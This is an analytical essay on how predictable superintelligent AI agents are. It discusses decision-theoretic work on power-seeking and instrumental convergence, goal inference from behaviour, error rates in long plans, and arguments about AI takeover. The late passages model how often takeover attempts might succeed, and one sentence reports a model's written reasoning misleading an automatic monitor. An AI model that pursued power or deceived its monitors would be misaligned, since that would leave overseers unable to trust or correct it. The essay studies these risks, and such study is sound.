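In his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described how people predict one another. When you take the intentional stance towards something, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it should believe and what it wants, then predict that it will do what makes sense given both. If you see a thirsty man put coins into a drinks machine, you can predict that he will press a button and reach into the tray, even if you know nothing about his brain.

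Dennett also described a "design stance", which predicts what something will do from how it works. People often switch to this stance when the intentional one fails. A Go player who treats KataGo as a rational opponent expects it to rescue a ring of stones that is about to be captured, but after learning how badly its network evaluates rings, the player expects it to leave the ring undefended.

The intentional stance gives less detailed predictions when the agent is cleverer than the person using it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why with the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by copying its moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they couldn't have known its moves without a machine's help, but they could expect it to win.

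Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, which takes its name from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, describes how people become less confident about an agent's exact actions and more confident about their final result as the agent becomes more intelligent. People can therefore still make some predictions about minds better than their own. But predicting the result requires knowing the agent's goal, as Deep Blue's programmers did when they built it to win at chess. If people don't know a superintelligence's goal, they may be confident that it will achieve that goal and still be unable to predict the result.

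A known weakness changes both halves of Vingean uncertainty. Someone who watches an opponent prepare a ring can predict that KataGo will fail to respond, which is a prediction about its moves. He also has to give up his confidence that the stronger player will win. Suppose a program wins 99% of ordinary games but only 10% of games against people who know its weakness. If one opponent in five knows it, the program wins

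0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 10% = 81%

of its games. An observer who has never heard of the weakness will expect 99% and be wrong. One who knows which opponents have learned the plan can predict almost every game. People could therefore predict an agent with a well-understood weakness better than a flawless one, as long as they also knew when the weakness would matter.

### What instrumental rationality predicts by itself

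Bostrom's convergence thesis suggests that people can predict a good deal about a superintelligence just by assuming it is rational. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to find out how much. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires could be anything, and asks which choices would be more likely than others.

Gallow first points out that resources might be useful to Sia if she had them, but it doesn't follow that she would be rational to pursue them. People often conflate these two claims. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, yet few people try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, developing advanced technology first would delay the milk.

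Someone might answer that a superintelligence could acquire resources at very little cost. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so to assume that Sia's costs are low is already to assume something about her desires. This is true, but the answer still has some force. If greater skill lets Sia gather the same resources in an hour instead of a year, she gives up less of whatever else she might have done with the time.

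To represent complete ignorance about Sia's desires, Gallow supposes that each world, meaning each detailed way things could turn out, gets a random score for how much Sia wants it. Every world has the same expected score, high scores are as likely as equally low ones, and each world's score is independent of the others. Sia then chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

If she has only two options, ignorance about her desires leaves the chances at 50% each, whatever the options are. With three or more, she is more likely to choose an option that leaves less to chance. Suppose that one option leads to a particular world for certain, another is equally likely to lead to either of two worlds, and another to any of four. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chances that she prefers each option to the other two are as follows:

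| Option | Spread of its expected utility, compared with a single world | Chance that Sia likes it best |
|---|---|---|
| One world for certain | 1 | 38% |
| Either of two worlds | 0.71 | 33% |
| Any of four worlds | 0.5 | 29% |

This happens because averages vary less than single scores. The value of the certain option is one world's score, while the value of the option with four possible worlds is an average of good and bad ones. The certain option is therefore more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst.

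Gallow finds two other biases. Sia is more likely to make choices that preserve her present desires, as Bostrom expected, and choices that leave her more options later. If one door leads to a single outcome and another lets her pick from three, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, so she takes the second door 75% of the time.

Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, better thinking, new technology or more resources. Sia might even leave more to chance by improving her own thinking, because she wouldn't know what her improved self would choose. He concludes that the biases he does find "at best weakly support" Bostrom's claim that the default outcome of creating a superintelligence is an existential catastrophe.

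The result depends heavily on how we model knowing nothing about Sia's desires. A paperclip maximiser is indifferent between two worlds that contain the same number of paperclips, however much they otherwise differ. Scoring worlds at random would almost never produce such an agent, because even nearly identical worlds would get unrelated scores. The goals people discuss, and those developers try to give AI systems, usually depend on a few features of the world. Gallow accepts random desires for the sake of argument and allows that training an agent for a task might make it more likely to want to do it. His conclusion is therefore strong evidence against deriving a catastrophe from rationality alone, but weaker evidence about the agents people are likely to build.

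### When is power worth having?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to convergence. He wanted to make the idea precise without the detailed assumptions of earlier theorems. Some of those theorems apply only to agents that add up rewards over time, or to a world divided into regions where resources grow by fixed rules. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events with a finite number of possible outcomes. The agent's utility function is drawn at random, in a way that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no goals in advance.

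Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that the claim may be of limited use for prediction. People often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power unless they know what it wants. Suppose an agent can take control of either a bank or a television network. Each would let it bring about some outcomes that the other would not. An agent that wants to fund a telescope will choose the bank, and one that wants to make everyone learn the same song will choose the network.

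We can predict more from the usefulness of power when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome could do everything the owner of the bank or the network could do, so whatever it wanted, it would be at least as well off with absolute power as with either one. The thesis is therefore most informative about the agents that worry people most, provided that those agents get such a chance and that taking it wouldn't require them to sacrifice or risk too much.

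### Relaxing the assumption of rationality

Gallow and Tarsney both assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Gallow calls his agent, Sia, "ideally rational", and Tarsney describes his assumption as substantive. Tarsney doubts the argument that optimisation would turn any advanced agent into a maximiser, and cites objections from Thornley and Bales.

In Tarsney's model, the agent ranks the situations it could move to, and this ranking doesn't depend on what it chose earlier. The choices of Thornley's agent do depend on earlier ones, because it refuses any option worse than one it has already turned down. To predict how it would respond to an offer of power, people would have to know its history. For example, if it had given up a bank for a television network, it might refuse to swap the network for a slightly smaller bank, even though it would have been free to make that swap if it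 had started with the network.

Agents can also behave very differently while each follows a respectable theory of rationality. Gallow gives an example related to Newcomb's problem, in which an agent called Sia wants only paperclips. Later today she can pay one paperclip or refuse. An infallible predictor has already given her 100 paperclips if it predicted that she would pay, and nothing if it didn't. Before choosing, she can pay 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction.

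Suppose that Sia always does whatever she would be most pleased to learn she had done. If she knows the prediction, she won't pay, because she can no longer learn anything good from paying. The predictor will have foreseen this, so she will end up with nothing. If she doesn't know the prediction, she will pay, since paying would be a sign that she had already received 100.

On the more orthodox view, an agent should predict its own later choices and plan around them, so Sia would give up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant of the prediction, give up one more, and finish with 9. On a less orthodox view, she should form the best plan and keep to it, so she would refuse to give up the 90, give up the one even though she knew the prediction, and finish with 99. Someone who knew that Sia was rational, and knew exactly what she wanted, would still need to know which view she followed to predict her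 choices.

Ordinary mistakes affect predictions in different ways, depending on whether they are random. Take the agent that chooses the door with three outcomes 75% of the time. If it makes one decision in five by tossing a coin, it takes that door

0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%

of the time. The prediction becomes slightly weaker but still points the right way. Suppose instead that in two decisions out of five, the agent refuses to consider the door with more outcomes because it dislikes comparing them. It now takes that door only 0.6 × 75% = 45% of the time, so anyone who predicted that it would prefer more choices would usually be wrong. Gallow notes that this needn't even be a mistake, since a longer menu takes more effort to consider.

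Systematic errors can also make an agent seek *more* power than is good for its goals. Some people keep making money long after they have stopped needing more. An AI that was often rewarded for gathering resources during training might do the same, so imperfect rationality is not always a reason to expect less power-seeking.

### Long plans and shared errors

Random errors matter most when an agent has to get many steps right in a row, because an agent that rarely fails at any single step can still fail at most of its long plans. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and fails if any one of them fails. If each step has an independent 1% chance of failing, the plan succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each step has only a 0.1% chance of failing, the plan succeeds about 90% of the time.

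But an agent can often reduce random errors by repeating its work. Suppose it answers a question with a yes or a no and is wrong 10% of the time. If it makes three independent attempts and takes the majority answer, it goes wrong only when at least two attempts do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

If all three attempts always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. Suppose that the agent uses this method at every step of the plan, and that each attempt has about a 1% chance of being wrong:

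| Errors at each step | Plan succeeds with one attempt per step | Plan succeeds with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent between attempts | 37% | 97% |
| Half independent, half shared by all three | 37% | 60% |
| Shared by all three | 37% | 37% |

In a domain where the agent is usually wrong, taking a majority vote of its attempts makes it wrong more often. If each attempt at a yes-or-no question is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time.

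Hägele and colleagues' measurements of random error in language models are, by themselves, weak evidence of how often a capable agent would fail, because an agent with spare computing power could check its work and remove most of that error. Most of the remaining error would be shared error, which is also the kind people have some chance of predicting.

This reasoning has limits. Many plans can still succeed after a failed step because the agent can notice the failure and try again. Repetition also takes time, which an agent in a fast-moving conflict might not have.

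### Reading an agent's goals from its behaviour

People usually infer what someone wants from what he does, but this works only if they also know how well he chooses. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't determine both what an agent wants and how well it chooses.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner turns these scores into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's skill, habits and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even then, for any reward function, some planner would produce the same behaviour.

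Suppose a man carries an umbrella whenever it rains and never at other times. These explanations all fit:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To stay dry | Well |
| To get wet | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | By a fixed habit |
| To carry an umbrella when it rains, and only then | By doing whatever he wants most at that moment |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The explanation that the man wants to get wet and chooses badly is about as simple as the explanation that he wants to stay dry and chooses well, because a programmer could turn one into the other by adding two minus signs. The explanation that he has a fixed habit is simpler still. It needs little more than a description of his behaviour, and no explanation can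 be much shorter than that, because it has to imply the behaviour. A realistic account of somebody's wishes and biases would probably be longer.

An observer who picks a reward function that fits a person's behaviour might pick the wrong one. If he then does his best to maximise it, he can't rule out a result at least half as bad, by the person's true wishes, as the worst possible mistake.

The four explanations make the same predictions as long as the man stays as he is, but different predictions if he gets better at choosing. If he wanted to stay dry, he will keep carrying the umbrella, but if he wanted to get wet, he will leave it at home. This is a problem for anyone who expects a superintelligence to repair its own reasoning, because they could know everything it had done before the repair and still not know what it would do afterwards.

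Programs that infer goals from behaviour usually treat people as "noisily rational", meaning that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. This works well if the mistakes are random, but leads to wrong conclusions when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly. If a man has been trying to give up smoking for years but buys cigarettes every morning, such a program will infer that he wants to smoke, and will assign a higher probability to this wrong conclusion the longer it observes him.

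The result depends on the computer language used to measure the length of a description, and a programmer could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state their conclusion for "reasonable" languages, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of these, which is the same difficulty that Leike and Hutter met with AIXI. The result also covers only observers who assume nothing about what people want or how they think. In practice, people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from behaviour alone, such as that hardly anybody wants to get wet.

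People can't safely make the same assumptions about an AI, but they have other evidence. Developers know how they trained it, and they can examine its internal workings and read its written reasoning. KataGo's training rewarded winning, so people don't conclude that it is generous when it gives away two stones. This evidence needs careful interpretation because a system may not acquire the goal that its training rewarded. Its written reasoning can also mislead, as Claude Mythos 5's misled one of Anthropic's automatic monitors.

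### Does the danger depend on full rationality?

In the discussion beneath Arbital's article on efficiency, one commenter argued that worries about superintelligence don't apply only to a flawless agent, which would mean that evidence of gaps isn't enough to dismiss them. The commenter had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that needed an agent to be better than people in every way. Such efficiency would be enough to produce many of the effects that people discuss, but almost none of them require it. The commenter also argued that neither the problem of making an AI safe nor the AI's economic value would change in kind when its last weakness disappeared. The only change would be in how hard it was for humans to do anything useful.

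The commenter also thought that assuming superiority in every way made the safety problem *easier*. One possible reason is that an agent without gaps would at least understand what its designers meant. As a first step, the commenter was willing to assume something more modest, that an AI would be epistemically efficient relative to an average college graduate, meaning that the graduate couldn't predict which way its estimates would be wrong.

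A defender of the article replied that efficiency is very plausible given enough cognitive power, and that assuming it is a quick way to answer people who expect an AI to overlook some obvious strategy. But the defender conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs. An AI matters only if it is efficient in *some* domain, because otherwise it couldn't even play superhuman chess.

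The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith based his 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, on a similarly limited assumption. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring great power in today's world, such as scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering, or persuasion. Such a system could be very bad at other things, such as poetry, cooking and moral philosophy. He also assumes that these systems make and carry out plans, and that they understand what they could gain from power over people.

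Whether a weakness protects people depends on whether the agent's plans involve it. Suppose that an agent has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step of a 100-step plan, except at steps that require it to understand human motives, where the chance is 20%. If five steps require this, the plan succeeds about 30% of the time. If the agent knows about its weakness and finds a plan with only one such step, it succeeds about 72% of the time. A weakness the agent doesn't know about therefore protects people better than one it can plan around, though people could easily be mistaken about which kind they are relying on.

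An agent's general inefficiency offers less protection than a weakness at a crucial step. Christiano (2015) estimated that a 5% handicap hardly matters in a single contest between two rivals, but would matter much more with many competitors. He also warned that people are bad at estimating such handicaps, since it is easy to argue that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective.

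Sohl-Dickstein draws a more hopeful conclusion from imperfect rationality. He expects AI that goes wrong to cause harm the way industrial accidents do, and thinks this is more likely than a takeover by an AI pursuing its own goal. A takeover would presumably take many steps toward the same goal, and an agent whose aims kept shifting would rarely complete them, whereas an accident may need only one bad action by a system that controls something important.

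This is a reason to expect a smaller share of takeover attempts to succeed, but the number of attempts matters too. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds. People might learn from the early failures and prevent the rest, as they do after industrial accidents. They would have less opportunity to learn if the attempts happened at the same time or the failures were hard to notice.

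Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, questions whether an AI would follow its incentives. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he discusses the argument that powerful AI will inevitably seek power because power helps with so many tasks. He thinks people who make this argument mistake a vague claim about incentives for a proof. They assume that an AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal and derive all its other behavior from it, while the models Anthropic has studied are psychologically much more complicated. An AI might have an incentive to take control and never act on it, just as most accountants who could steal from their employers never do.

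Amodei still finds a more moderate worry plausible, that training produces strange behaviour for many different reasons and that some of it could be persistent, coherent and destructive. If an AI doesn't reliably follow its incentives, people also lose one of their few ways to predict it. They can't assume it will seek power whenever power would be useful, or leave people alone whenever harming them would gain it nothing.
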